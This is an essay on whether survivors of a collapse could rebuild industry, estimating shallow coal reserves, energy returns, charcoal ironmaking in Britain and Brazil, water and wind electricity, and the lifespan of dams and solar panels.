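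tonnes of overburden per tonne of coal ≈ 1.5 × depth of cover ÷ thickness of seam

Suppose a worker with a shovel and a barrow can shift 10 tonnes of material a day, counting both overburden and coal.

| Thickness of seam | Depth of cover | Overburden per tonne of coal | Coal per worker per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4 m | 3 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |
| 2 m | 20 m | 15 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes |
| 2 m | 60 m | 45 tonnes | 0.2 tonnes |
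| 20 m | 60 m | 4.5 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes |

These figures are generous because they leave out hard rock, flooding and the work of hauling material out of the pit. But even the output in the second row would be useful. A worker who dug 0.6 tonnes a day for 250 days a year would produce about 150 tonnes. By Dartnell's figures for coppiced woodland, that coal would supply as much heat each year as 15 to 30 hectares of trees.

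Where a coal seam comes out on a hillside, people can tunnel in along it, and if the tunnel slopes gently upwards from the entrance, water drains out by itself. Some coal that agencies classify as underground would therefore be easier to get than surface-mineable coal under 60 metres of rock.

### Where the shallow coal is

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2024* estimates that the United States had 104.6 billion short tons of recoverable surface-minable coal at the start of 2025. (A short ton is 907 kilograms.) Another 144.7 billion would take underground mining.

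| State | Main type of coal | Surface-minable coal (billion short tons) | Years it would last at Britain's 1850 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Subbituminous | 38.4 | 770 |
| Wyoming | Subbituminous | 10.9 | 220 |
| Illinois | Bituminous | 10.0 | 200 |
| Texas | Lignite | 8.9 | 180 |
| Kentucky | Bituminous | 7.2 | 140 |
| North Dakota | Lignite | 6.4 | 130 |
| All others | Mixed | 22.8 | 460 |

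Bituminous coal is the hard black kind that powered Britain's industrial revolution. Subbituminous coal gives roughly a third less heat, and lignite, which is brown and damp, gives even less.

The official total could understate or overstate the coal that survivors could mine. The agency begins with 144.9 billion tons of mapped surface coal, then subtracts what miners would leave behind and what is off limits to them. Its *U.S. Coal Reserves* (2025) estimates that property rights, other land uses, and physical and environmental obstacles put about 47% of all mapped American coal off limits. After a collapse nobody would enforce property rights, so some of that coal would become available. But "surface-minable" means minable with modern machines, and the total includes coal regardless of what it would cost to mine. It may include a thin seam under 60 metres of rock, from which a worker with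 a shovel would get only 0.2 tonnes a day.

Almost half of the surface coal is in Montana and Wyoming, where few people live. The states east of the Mississippi have about 26.6 billion tons, much of it in Illinois, Kentucky and Ohio, close to big rivers that carried coal before there were railways. If people with simple tools could reach only a tenth of the eastern coal, they would still have enough for 50 years of mining at Britain's 1850 rate. Britain had about 21 million people then, so a few million survivors would need much less coal each year.

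Other countries are harder to assess. Halstead says the vast majority of the remaining coal resources are in the United States, China, Russia, Australia and India. About 60% of China's coal resources lie more than 1,000 metres down. The Latrobe Valley near Melbourne has brown coal more than 100 metres thick under as little as 10 to 20 metres of cover. This coal is well over half water, but people could dig it with shovels and dry it. Survivors in countries with little coal would have to trade for it or do without.

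### A second look at North Antelope Rochelle

Rodriguez argues that survivors would have enough coal. Her main evidence is the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced twice as much coal in 2018 as Britain did in 1850. She thinks people could reach its coal without particularly advanced technology.

The comparison is less impressive when measured in heat. The mine's subbituminous coal holds about 5,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, and good British coal perhaps 7,500. On those figures, the mine supplied about a third more heat than Britain did in 1850. The mine's output has since fallen. Halstead's essay *Should we buy coal mines?* puts it at 66 million tons a year, which would give slightly less heat than Britain's mines did in 1850.

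The mine's size is also a poor guide to how much coal survivors could dig there without explosives, excavators and trucks. Seams in this part of Wyoming are often at least 20 metres thick, so hand digging would yield more than in most places. But even at 1.8 tonnes per worker per day, matching the 2018 output would take about 200,000 diggers, in a state that now has fewer than 600,000 people.

They would then have to move the coal. The United States Energy Association credits the region's large shipments to its extensive rail lines, and the nearest river that can carry heavy barges is hundreds of kilometres away. Without trains, horses could pull far more coal on the surviving rails than on a dirt road, but only until the bridges failed.

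Once the pumps stopped at an open-pit coal mine, rain and groundwater would start to fill it. Its walls would slump, and the exposed coal would dry, crumble and sometimes catch fire on its own. The coal still buried behind the walls would be unharmed, since it has lasted for tens of millions of years, and flooding would protect it from the air. But the water would make the coal hard to reach. A pit one kilometre square and 50 metres deep holds 50 million tonnes of water. Pumping that out with an engine that wasted 99% of its heat, as the first practical steam engines did, would burn about 60,000 tonnes of coal. A hundred people digging would need well over a year to produce that much, so they would do better to cut a drain or open a new pit beside the old one.

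Wyoming's shallow coal may also be gone by the time anyone needs it. If companies mine 200 million tons a year, the state's 10.9 billion tons of recoverable surface coal will last about 55 years. Montana's coal is less likely to run out, because its working mines hold only 154 million tons of surface coal, or 0.4% of what the state has.

Thick, shallow coal seams still exist after more than two centuries of industrial mining, as at the North Antelope Rochelle mine. But southern Illinois is a more plausible place for a second industrial revolution to start.

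### How deep a simple engine can go

Away from hillsides and shallow pits, the main obstacle to mining coal is water, and pumping it out takes fuel. The share of coal left after powering the mine is 1 − 1/EROI, where EROI (energy return on investment) is the energy in the coal divided by the energy used to mine it. To deliver 100 tons to a forge, miners have to raise 102 tons at an EROI of 50, 111 tons at 10, 125 tons at 5, and 200 tons at 2.

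The EROI of a simple mine is easy to estimate, if lifting is the only cost:

EROI ≈ heat in a tonne of coal × engine efficiency ÷ work needed to lift the coal and its water

Suppose a tonne of coal holds 7,000 kilowatt-hours and 10 tonnes of water must be lifted with it. Lifting those 11 tonnes 100 metres takes about 3 kilowatt-hours of work. An engine that turns 1% of its heat into work burns about 300 kilowatt-hours of coal to do this, so the EROI is about 23.

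| Depth | EROI with a 1% engine | Share left | EROI with a 10% engine | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 47 | 98% | 470 | Over 99% |
| 100 m | 23 | 96% | 230 | Over 99% |
| 300 m | 8 | 87% | 78 | 99% |
| 1,000 m | 2.3 | 57% | 23 | 96% |

Real mines would do worse, because miners also need energy for cutting, ventilation, timber props and the iron in the engine, and some mines are much wetter. But the crudest engine is good enough for the first 100 metres, where survivors would start. Going deeper would require better engines. The best steam engines of the late nineteenth century were more than 10% efficient, and people with books and old machines to copy might reach that efficiency sooner than the first engineers did.

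### Why today's energy returns are a poor guide

Some writers worry about depletion because the measured energy return on investment (EROI) of fossil fuels has been falling. *What future for the Anthropocene?* (Bardi 2015) cites estimates that the EROI of American oil peaked at around 30 in the 1960s and had dropped below 20 by the early 2010s. EROI falls because the best deposits are used first, though better technology can reverse the decline for a while. Coal measured at the mine generally has a higher EROI than oil.

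Researchers disagree about which energy losses and inputs to count when calculating EROI. Suppose a mine delivers 30 units of energy as coal for each unit it uses, so its EROI is 30. A power station turns 35% of the coal's heat into electricity, which gives 10.5 units. If transport, the station and the power lines use another unit, the EROI at the socket is 10.5 ÷ 2, or about 5. Critics of mine-mouth figures say the lower number is what matters, since people use electricity and petrol rather than raw coal. Bardi defines EROI in terms of energy that can do work, so coal burned in the open air has no return, because heat alone cannot dig or pump.

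The right boundary for survivors would depend on how they used the fuel. A brick kiln or an ironworks needs heat, so the figure at the mine is a fair guide if the kiln or ironworks is next to the mine. A society that wants motors and electric light also has to count the losses in its engines and generators.

Even with the boundary settled, the modern average would not be the EROI that survivors faced. It covers every working deposit, including oil under deep water, whereas a small population could limit itself to the best coal left. It also includes the energy needed to make new machinery, while survivors would have salvaged steel and tools that took almost no energy to obtain. Those differences would raise survivors' EROI above today's average, but wasteful engines and a lack of explosives would lower it. Modern technology can also get a good return from deposits that have become too poor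 to give survivors anything. The average could therefore stay high for decades while the easy deposits disappeared, or keep falling while plenty of shallow coal remained.

### Oil and gas

Oil and gas would be much harder to get than coal. Edwin Drake's 1859 well in Pennsylvania, which started the American oil industry, struck oil only 21 metres down, whereas companies now commonly drill thousands of metres. Depth alone would not stop determined people. By 1835, salt makers in Sichuan, China, had drilled a well just over 1,000 metres deep using iron bits, bamboo cables and muscle power, and they burned natural gas from their wells to boil brine. But they drilled where earlier wells had already found brine and gas. Survivors could use old maps to find oil and gas fields, but companies would already have drained most of them. Oil in shale would be out of reach, since it barely flows until crews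 crack the rock with water and sand at very high pressure.

Old wells would help for a time. Many ageing American wells still yield a barrel or two a day when pumped, and a windmill or a small engine could drive the pump. Two barrels hold about as much heat as half a tonne of coal. A community with a few such wells would have lamp fuel and, more usefully, lubricating oil for its machines. Eventually the steel tubing would corrode, or sand and water would clog the well, and survivors might not be able to make new pipe. Shale wells would be much less useful, because their flow often falls by more than half in the first year.

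Stored petrol and diesel would not last long either. Petrol loses its lighter parts and forms gum, often within a year, and diesel keeps somewhat longer. Rodriguez expects survivors to replace both with alcohol or wood gas when they run out or go bad. Crude oil keeps for decades. The US government stores its emergency oil in salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico, but survivors would have to pump water in underneath to get it out, and then refine it. A simple still could produce lamp oil, but little good petrol.

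Natural gas is the least portable of the three fuels. Without working pipelines and compressors, people could burn it only near the well.

None of this would stop a second industrial revolution from starting, since the first was well under way before anyone drilled for oil. It would matter later, when survivors would have to run tractors, lorries and aircraft on electricity, or on fuel made from coal or plants.

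### Should people leave the coal in the ground?

MacAskill thinks people should leave coal in the ground partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it, a reason he gave in Big Issue's *Act now to stop Terminator future, says ethicist William MacAskill* (2022). He also suggested at a conference that philanthropists might buy a coal mine and close it.

Halstead spent about 50 hours on the idea of buying coal mines to keep the coal in the ground, spoke to more than 10 experts and came out against it. Buyers would have to pay about $10,000 an acre to restore the land and also replace the landowner's lost royalties. For the North Antelope Rochelle mine, that would bring the cost of a 20-year lease to more than $6 billion. On federal land, which holds between 33% and 40% of American coal, a company that doesn't mine its lease loses it. Halstead also doubts that closing an American mine would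 change much, since American demand for coal is already falling.

One commenter on the essay roughly estimated how much leaving fossil fuels in the ground would help recovery. The commenter assumed a 2% chance of collapse, a 5% chance that survivors would then fail to industrialise, and that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would cut that risk of failure by a twentieth. The commenter estimated that keeping an extra 1% of the world's coal in the ground would cost about $500 billion and lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by about five in a million, and that government spending on clean energy research would do about 20 times as much good per dollar.

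MacAskill's own estimates make coal more valuable, because he thinks losing the easy fossil fuels would cut the chance of recovery by at least five percentage points. With the same 2% chance of collapse, saving all of them would lower the overall risk by about 1,000 in a million. At the commenter's prices, saving all the coal would cost $50 trillion, so each $500 billion would lower the risk by 10 in a million, only twice the commenter's figure. But most of the money would be spent on deep coal that survivors could never use. Protecting a few billion tons of shallow coal near rivers would cost far less and keep much of the benefit.

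Paying to keep that shallow coal in the ground makes sense only if companies would otherwise mine it. The commenter assumed that only 5% of minable coal would be left without intervention, which looks too pessimistic. On the medium-low path that Halstead considers most likely under current policy, the world would emit about 850 billion tonnes of carbon between 2019 and 2100. Depending on how much fuel is recoverable, that would leave about 20% to 70% of it in the ground. But the remaining coal would be disproportionately deep, because companies mine the shallow seams first. MacAskill's worry is therefore more reasonable than the total suggests, though it applies mainly to places like Wyoming.

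AI could make recoverable fossil fuels run out sooner. Halstead considers a future in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 10% a year. If the AI systems driving that growth used whatever energy was cheapest and ignored the climate, they might burn all the recoverable fossil fuel. Halstead thinks this is unlikely, since the same progress would probably make clean energy cheaper. If it did happen, a catastrophe late in the boom would leave survivors with much less coal than one in the next few years.

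*The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes a government stockpile instead, like the one for oil. It would cost much less than buying up the world's coal. Ten years of Britain's 1850 output is about 500 million tons, which would cost $12.5 billion at $25 a ton, before transport and storage. But that much coal, piled 10 metres high, would cover about 50 square kilometres, and large heaps can catch fire by themselves. A stockpile beside a navigable river would make sense as a starter supply for one region, but larger reserves would be better left in the ground.

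Clover (2022), reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, thinks many readers would find it absurd, or at least too abstract, to cut emissions so that survivors have fossil fuels left to burn. It also seems odd to save coal for a later industrial civilization that could warm the planet by burning it.

A second industrialization would cause fairly little warming. Halstead's best guess is that burning 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon, more than any of the estimates of what is recoverable, would leave the world about 7°C warmer than before the industrial revolution. That is roughly 2°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, including the carbon people have already emitted. More than half of the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted came after 1990. Survivors who burned as much as the world did up to 1990 would therefore release at most about 215 billion tonnes of carbon and add about 0.4°C. Burning all of America's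 recoverable surface coal would add about 0.1°C.

That warming would add to whatever the first civilization had already caused. The larger danger is that the survivors' descendants would keep burning coal after they no longer needed it, as people did the first time.

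## Building industry without fossil fuels

Some survivors would have no coal, the case Dartnell's essay considers. They could drive machines with wind and falling water, as people did for centuries before steam engines, but heat would be harder to get.

A wood-fired kiln can reach the roughly 900°C needed to turn limestone into lime and the 1,000°C needed to harden most bricks. Cement and most glass need around 1,450°C, and the hottest part of a blast furnace is hotter still. People in Britain first burned coal in large amounts for heat. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal in 1800.

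### Iron from trees

Before they had coal, ironmakers used charcoal, which is wood baked with too little air for it to burn away. Charcoal heats the furnace, and its carbon removes oxygen from the ore. Solar mirrors and electric heaters can replace the heat but not the carbon.

The woodland needed to make a tonne of iron follows from three numbers:

hectares per tonne of iron = charcoal per tonne of iron ÷ (wood per hectare × charcoal per tonne of wood)

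Members of Instituto Aço Brasil used 723 kilograms of charcoal per tonne of pig iron (the crude, brittle iron that comes out of a blast furnace) in 2025, according to its yearbook of Brazil's steel industry, *Anuário Estatístico* (2026). *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, by the economic historians Clark and Jacks, uses a yield of 1.27 tons of dry wood an acre each year for English woodland, or 3.2 tonnes a hectare. Eucalyptus in Brazil grows much faster. CNA (2025), the country's farming confederation, puts its yield at 35 to 40 cubic metres a hectare each year, which is about 19 tonnes when dry.

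If a good kiln makes one tonne of charcoal from four tonnes of dry wood, making a tonne of iron a year takes 0.723 ÷ (3.2 × 0.25), or 0.9 hectares, of English coppice. Survivors would probably start with worse equipment, so the last row of the table assumes kilns that need nearly seven tonnes of wood per tonne of charcoal and furnaces that burn two tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron. Britain made roughly 200,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1800 and 2.3 million in 1850.

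| Wood and equipment | Woodland per million tonnes of iron a year | For Britain's 1800 output | For Britain's 1850 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian eucalyptus, modern kilns and furnaces | 150,000 ha | 30,000 ha | 350,000 ha |
| English coppice, modern kilns and furnaces | 900,000 ha | 180,000 ha | 2.1 million ha |
| English coppice, crude kilns and furnaces | 4.2 million ha | 840,000 ha | 9.6 million ha |

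The historian Tony Wrigley wrote in a VoxEU column that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with trees. The last row of the table comes to a little under half of the island, but Wrigley assumed less productive woodland. In a passage from his book, reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations*, he estimates that matching a million tons of coal a year would take 2 million acres of forest. At that yield, crude methods would have needed about four-fifths of the island, and turning the pig iron into tougher wrought iron would have taken still more charcoal.

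Wrigley's claim is therefore about right for old methods. With modern kilns and furnaces and the better woodland yield, making the same amount of iron would take woodland covering about a tenth of Britain. Survivors who knew how to build a good furnace could make more than four times as much iron from the same wood, so a handbook on furnaces might reduce the woodland needed by millions of hectares.

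Ironmaking was only part of the demand for heat, and estimates of how much coal a hectare of woodland can replace vary up to eightfold.

| Estimate | Coal that a hectare of wood replaces each year | Woodland to replace Britain's 1850 coal output |
|---|---|---|
| Dartnell | 5 to 10 tonnes | 5 to 10 million ha |
| Clark and Jacks | 2.2 tonnes | 23 million ha |
| Wrigley | 1.2 tonnes | 40 million ha |

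The island of Great Britain covers about 21 million hectares, so the two lower yields would have required more land than there was. Dartnell's estimate looks too high for ordinary woodland. Dartnell also says that willow or miscanthus grass could quadruple the 4 to 5 tonnes an acre that broadleaf trees yield. That would be 40 to 50 tonnes a hectare, at least as much as Brazilian eucalyptus yields, measured by freshly cut weight.

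### Brazil's charcoal furnaces

Brazil is the best evidence that charcoal can support a large iron industry. O Papel's *Brasil bate recorde de produção e exportação de celulose em 2025* (2026) reports that pig-iron makers in two states, Minas Gerais and Espírito Santo, used 3.1 million tonnes of charcoal in 2025. The steelmakers covered by the national yearbook used 1.5 million tonnes. If the two figures do not overlap, the combined charcoal was enough to make about 6 million tonnes of iron, nearly three times what Britain made in 1850.

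At average growth rates, that takes about a million hectares of eucalyptus. *Produção da Extração Vegetal e da Silvicultura 2024*, the forestry survey by Brazil's national statistics agency, IBGE, counted 7.7 million hectares of it, most of which supply other industries such as paper. Charcoal iron is also exported. According to S&P Global, the United States imported about 3.4 million tonnes of Brazilian pig iron in 2025, much of it from charcoal furnaces.

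Survivors could not simply copy this industry. Its growers depend on warm weather, selected trees and fertiliser, and its lorries and harvesting machines burn diesel. But eucalyptus grows back from the stump, so the plantations would keep producing wood after the fertiliser ran out, though more slowly. Brazil also has rich iron ore and many large dams. In *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels*, Lall (2015) proposed Brazil as the answer to Dartnell's question, and it is at least as good a candidate as Scandinavia and Canada, the places Dartnell's essay suggested.

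### Land, distance and forests

Wood and food compete less for land in Brazil than they did in pre-industrial Britain, because plantations have been spreading mostly on to worn-out pasture. Sinpacel (2026), a paper-industry association, says the country has about 100 million hectares of degraded land and added 234,000 hectares of plantation in 2024. Once grown, the new plantations could supply enough wood to smelt about 1.5 million tonnes of iron a year.

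Whether there would be enough land to replace coal with wood would depend on the population. By Wrigley's figures, England and Wales burned coal worth about 94 gigajoules per person each year in the 1850s. Replacing that coal with wood from English coppice would take about 1.5 hectares per person. Two million survivors in Britain would need 3 million hectares, a seventh of the island, leaving plenty for farms. Twenty million people would need 30 million hectares, more than the whole island. A small industrial society could therefore run on wood, but it could not grow to Victorian size without another source of heat.

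Distance is a separate problem, because wood is bulky and charcoal crumbles into dust when a cart shakes it. If a quarter of the surrounding land were coppice, an ironworks making 10,000 tonnes a year would need wood from up to about 11 kilometres away with good equipment. With crude equipment, oxen would have to haul wood or charcoal up to 23 kilometres over bad roads. Survivors would do better to build many small works, or to put ironworks beside rivers.

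People who are short of fuel also tend to cut the nearest forest before they plant a new one. Embrapa (2025), Brazil's agricultural research agency, says that eucalyptus plantations for steelmaking relieve the pressure on native forest. But the first harvest takes six or seven years, or longer in a cool climate, and until then the furnaces need wood from elsewhere. England faced this kind of shortage before it had much coal. Nef (1977) found that between 1550 and 1640 the price of wood there rose much faster than that of any other commodity.

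### Did Britain need its coal?

The English escaped the shortage by burning coal, and economic historians disagree about whether they had to. Wrigley argues that every economy before coal could use only what plants grew each year. Land used to raise sheep or grow wood for smelting iron could not also grow wheat, so growth had to stop once land ran short. Coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half by about 1700 and 92% in the 1850s. Kenneth Pomeranz makes a similar case about China, whose coal lay far from its cities. Robert Allen also credits cheap coal with a large part, along with Britain's high wages. Joel Mokyr, whose view Economics Observatory contrasts with theirs, thinks the industrial revolution did not depend on coal.

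Clark and Jacks make the most detailed argument on Mokyr's side. They collected more than 200 leases on coal land in north-east England and found that mine operators paid landowners only about a tenth of the price of coal at the pit. If owners had expected costs to rise steeply as the shallow seams ran out, they would have held their coal back or charged far more for it. In a simulation of that case, rents in the 1740s were 42% of the price. The low rents suggest that people at the time expected deeper coal to cost little more than shallow coal, which is also evidence against the claim that the first miners took all the coal worth having.

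They then imagined a Europe with no coal at all. Heating English homes with English firewood in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all the country's farmland, but merchants could have imported wood from the Baltic and Canada. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of at most 2% of national income, and industry's fuel would have cost at least another 4%. Ironmakers would probably have moved to where the trees were. Cotton mills used little fuel, and they contributed far more to growth than coal mining did. Without the advances in textiles, output per person in the 1860s would have been at least 23% lower, compared with 0.2% lower if coal mining had never improved.

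A small share of national income is weak evidence that an input is easy to replace. Water makes up very little of a farmer's costs, but crops can't grow without it. Clark and Jacks allow for this by pricing the replacement, but they use shipping costs and wood prices from a time when few people burned Baltic timber. They concede that heavier demand would have raised those prices, and call their conclusion about heavy industry only an interesting suggestion.

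Fernihough and O'Rourke, in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, found that being close to coal made European cities much larger from 1800 onwards. Because people may have looked harder for coal near growing cities, the study also compared cities by their distance from rocks of the age in which most European coal formed. The method is good, but it explains where industry settled on a continent that had coal and doesn't show whether industry would have grown without any.

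For survivors, the dispute is mostly about how fast industry could grow and how large it could get. Wrigley's limits apply to a country that is already full, and survivors would have far more land per person than the Victorians did. But they would probably not have a merchant fleet or a Baltic trade, so they might not get the cheap imported wood that Clark and Jacks rely on. Both arguments are compatible with a wood-fired industry that starts small and grows slowly.

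### From a waterwheel to a power line

Cotton spinning needs mechanical power, and most of Britain had plenty of falling water to supply it. *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"* (Jonell, Jones and colleagues, 2024) compares the power in Britain's rivers with the power that textile mills reported using in 1838. No county used more than 14% of its waterpower, and most used under 2%. But mills in Greater Manchester crowded onto a few rivers and used about 26% of the waterpower in their basin, in a climate drier than today's. Mill owners there bought steam engines partly to keep working when the rivers ran low. Without coal, they would have had to spread out to other rivers, and survivors of a collapse would have to do the same.

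Waterwheels also helped to make iron. According to teaching notes from the University of Toronto, they were driving bellows and forge hammers by the later Middle Ages. But a waterwheel can power only machines on the riverbank. Electricity removes that limit, and survivors could produce it with old parts:

1. Falling water turns a wheel. Its power in kilowatts is 9.8 × flow in cubic metres a second × height of the fall in metres × efficiency. One cubic metre a second falling 5 metres on to a wheel that is 40% efficient gives about 20 kilowatts.
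2. Belts or gears speed up the shaft, because the wheel turns about ten times a minute and most generators need to turn more than a thousand times. A gearbox from a lorry might do.
3. The fast shaft turns a generator, which moves magnets past coils of copper wire and so drives a current through them. Survivors could take one from a vehicle or a hospital's emergency power supply. Many ordinary factory motors will also generate current if something else turns them.
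4. An operator keeps the speed steady by opening and closing a gate in the water channel. Otherwise the voltage rises whenever people switch off their lights.
5. A transformer raises the voltage before the current enters a long line, since wires waste less energy at high voltage, and another lowers it at the far end.

After losses in the belts and the generator, this wheel would supply about 16 kilowatts, enough for lights, a few pumps and a workshop.

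A windmill can turn the same generator, but its power varies with the cube of the wind speed, so it loses seven-eighths of its power when the wind speed halves. People would need batteries, and could make simple ones from scrap lead and acid. None of this requires recent technology. Britain's first electricity generator, which ran on water, dates to 1868, and the first wind turbine to generate electricity dates to 1887, according to a VoxEU column on ending Britain's carbon emissions. By the 1930s wind power was fairly common on American farms.

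### Steel and heat from electricity

Electricity is most valuable for melting scrap steel. In an electric arc furnace, a current jumps between carbon rods and the scrap, heating the metal to about 1,600°C. This takes far less energy than starting from ore because the oxygen has already been removed. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022) gives 0.58 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 0.22 kilowatt-hours of heat per kilogram of steel, compared with about 5 kilowatt-hours of coal and coke per kilogram of iron in a blast furnace.

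The village's 16 kilowatts would not be enough, because a furnace that heats slowly loses its heat before the steel melts. Survivors would need hundreds of kilowatts at once. A small hydroelectric plant of 1,000 kilowatts, running half the time, could melt about 5,500 tonnes of scrap a year, or perhaps half that in a small, badly insulated furnace. Between 36 and 72 such plants could match Britain's iron output in the year 1800 without felling any trees.

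The furnace also uses up its carbon rods. According to Instituto Aço Brasil, the country's steelmakers used about 16,000 tonnes of them in 2025, or roughly 2 kilograms per tonne of steel from electric furnaces. The best rods are graphite, which manufacturers make from oil products at nearly 3,000°C. Early arc furnaces used simpler rods of baked carbon, and survivors could probably make similar rods from charcoal and tar.

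Making new iron from ore is harder than melting scrap because the oxygen has to be removed. If electricity provided the heat, ironmakers would need carbon only to remove the oxygen, about 320 kilograms for each tonne of iron. That would roughly halve the charcoal they need and the woodland that supplies it. Swedish engineers ran electric furnaces of this kind on hydropower and charcoal before the First World War, which makes them a good model for survivors with a river and a forest. Hydrogen can replace the carbon, but making iron that way takes more than five times as much energy as melting scrap and requires a much more complicated plant.

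Electric kilns could also fire brick, lime and glass. Ordinary heating wire works up to about 1,100°C, and silicon carbide rods up to about 1,500°C. But kilns need a lot of electricity. The village with 16 kilowatts could fire only about 200 bricks a day, even if it used its whole supply. In the 1850s, England and Wales burned coal containing about 470 terawatt-hours of heat each year, more than three times the electricity that Norway's hydroelectric plants now produce annually. Survivors would therefore save electricity for steel, motors and light, and keep burning wood for most of their bricks and lime.

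### Dams without spare parts

A working hydroelectric dam would be the most useful thing survivors could inherit. The world's dams produce well over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, about nine times the heat in that Victorian coal, and one medium-sized dam could power an ironworks and a town. Dams also need little outside power to start, so grid operators often start them first after a blackout.

Most hydroelectric plants would stop running soon after their staff left. When a grid fails, the generators have nowhere to send their power and shut down to prevent damage. Branches and silt then block the intakes. An abandoned earth dam may also wash away in a flood if nobody opens the gates and water pours over the top.

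If some operators stayed, a large dam's parts would wear out at different rates. The concrete can last a century or more. The steel turbines can run for several decades unless sand in the water wears them down. The insulation on the generators' copper windings usually lasts 30 to 50 years, and the bearings need clean oil. Electronic controls may fail within 15 or 20 years. Skilled people without new parts could probably keep the dam running for a few decades, and for longer if they dismantled some of its generators to repair the others.

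Small, old hydroelectric plants would probably do better than large modern ones. Many date from before 1930, and some still have mechanical governors, which control the flow of water without a computer. After a failed AI takeover, survivors could run these plants without having to trust networked control systems. A local blacksmith might be able to make some of the parts.

### How long solar panels last

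Solar panels have no moving parts, so they could produce power for years without maintenance. Dartnell, quoted by Lall, estimated that they lose about 1% of their output a year. Later measurements suggest that they lose slightly less.

| Evidence | Average loss of output a year |
|---|---|
| Dartnell's estimate | 1% |
| Nearly 11,000 samples worldwide | 0.9% |
| Average from an American national laboratory | 0.75% |
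| Australian industry's expectation, 85% of output left after 30 years | 0.5% |
| French panels from 1992, with 91.7% left after 20 years | 0.4% |
| One owner's 14-year-old panels, with about 94% left | 0.4% |

The largest data set comes from researchers at the University of New South Wales, who found that up to a fifth of the samples did 1.5 times worse than average. SolarQuotes, an Australian solar website, reported their results in 2026 and is also the source for the French test. The American average and the 14-year-old panels are from Hackaday's *After Trucking Them Home, Old Solar Panels Keep On Trucking* (2025), and the expectation for 30 years is from an Australian Government page. The small cases are a less reliable guide because people seldom write about panels that failed.

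If solar panels lost 0.9% of their remaining output each year, they would produce 64% of their original power after 50 years and 40% after a century. For the worst fifth of panels, which lose about 1.35% a year, the figures would be 51% and 26%. The century figures are speculative, because few panels are even 40 years old. Cracked glass, corroded joints and damp can also make a panel fail suddenly.

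Survivors would have many solar panels to choose from, including discarded ones. The NSW Government's *Second life solar* describes a trial in which 89% of panels sent for disposal still worked fully. In a larger test of more than 5,000 panels, 55% did.

A solar power system's electronics would fail first. Inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current used by the grid, often last only 10 to 15 years. But direct current can charge batteries, heat water and run some motors without an inverter, so a clinic with a few dozen panels could keep its lights and refrigerator running for decades. Heavy industry would still need steadier power, because panels produce none at night.

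### What it would cost to build more

Published estimates of energy return on investment (EROI) usually put hydroelectric dams at 50 to 100, wind turbines at about 20, and new solar panels at 10 to 30. Even an EROI of 10 leaves 90% of the energy for other uses. Battery storage lowers the figures for wind and solar because batteries take energy to make.

Salvaged machines would do far better than these averages, and new ones that survivors built themselves would do worse. A one-kilowatt windmill built from wood, a salvaged generator and 200 kilograms of new charcoal iron might produce 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year. Making the iron would take wood containing about 3,200 kilowatt-hours of energy, and the windmill would generate that much in under two years. If it lasted ten years, its energy return on investment (EROI) would be about 5, not counting the carpenters' food. That would leave a useful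 surplus, and the EROI would improve as builders learned to make larger, longer-lasting windmills.

Survivors could not make new solar cells without a chemical industry, very clean workshops and precise machines, much like those needed for computer chips. Manufacturers first heat quartz with carbon in an arc furnace, which gives silicon that is about 99% pure. Solar cells need much purer silicon, so manufacturers turn the silicon into a gas using hydrogen chloride, distil the gas, and break it down on hot rods to get silicon with less than one part in a million of impurities. They melt this at over 1,400°C, grow it into crystals and cut slices thinner than a fingernail. Then they add tiny, exact amounts of other elements and print metal contacts on the surface.

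Solar cells can be made without purified silicon. The VoxEU column credits Charles Fritts with the first commercial solar panel, in 1881. His cells used selenium and gold, but turned only about 1% of sunlight into electricity, against more than 20% for a good panel today. As their old panels failed, survivors would do better to replace them with windmills and water turbines, at least until they had rebuilt a chemical industry.

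## Scrap metal, poorer ores and phosphorus

Windmills and water turbines need steel for their shafts and copper for their generators. Brown's argument that survivors would have hardly any metal is strongest for copper, and much weaker for iron and any metal they could salvage.

### Poorer copper ore

Companies have been mining poorer copper ore for decades. AME, a mining research firm, calculated the average grades of the ore mined in 2005 and 2023.

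| Type of copper ore | Grade in 2005 | Grade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-pit sulphide | 0.78% | 0.52% |
| Underground sulphide | 1.39% | 0.96% |
| Open-pit oxide | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| World average | 0.75% | 0.56% |

AME attributes the decline in average ore grade mostly to falling grades at some of the largest old mines and to new mines opening on low-grade deposits. It expects the average to stay near 0.56% for the next five years. The average has fallen 40% since 1991, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in *Acid test* (2026), an article on the news site Mining.com.

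A lower grade means more rock:

tonnes of ore per tonne of copper = 1 ÷ (grade × share of the copper recovered)

To produce a tonne of copper, a mill that recovers 90% of the metal needs about 150 tonnes of ore at a grade of 0.75% and 200 tonnes at 0.56%. Miners also have to remove waste rock to reach the ore. The amount of ore needed rises faster as the grade falls. A fall from 5% to 4% adds 6 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, while a fall from 0.6% to 0.5% adds 37.

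Machines have to blast and haul all this rock and grind it to powder to free the grains of copper mineral. Workers then mix the powder with water and chemicals and blow air through it, so that the copper minerals stick to the bubbles and float off. Most of the energy and water goes into handling rock before smelting starts, so the amount needed per tonne of copper rises as the ore grade falls.

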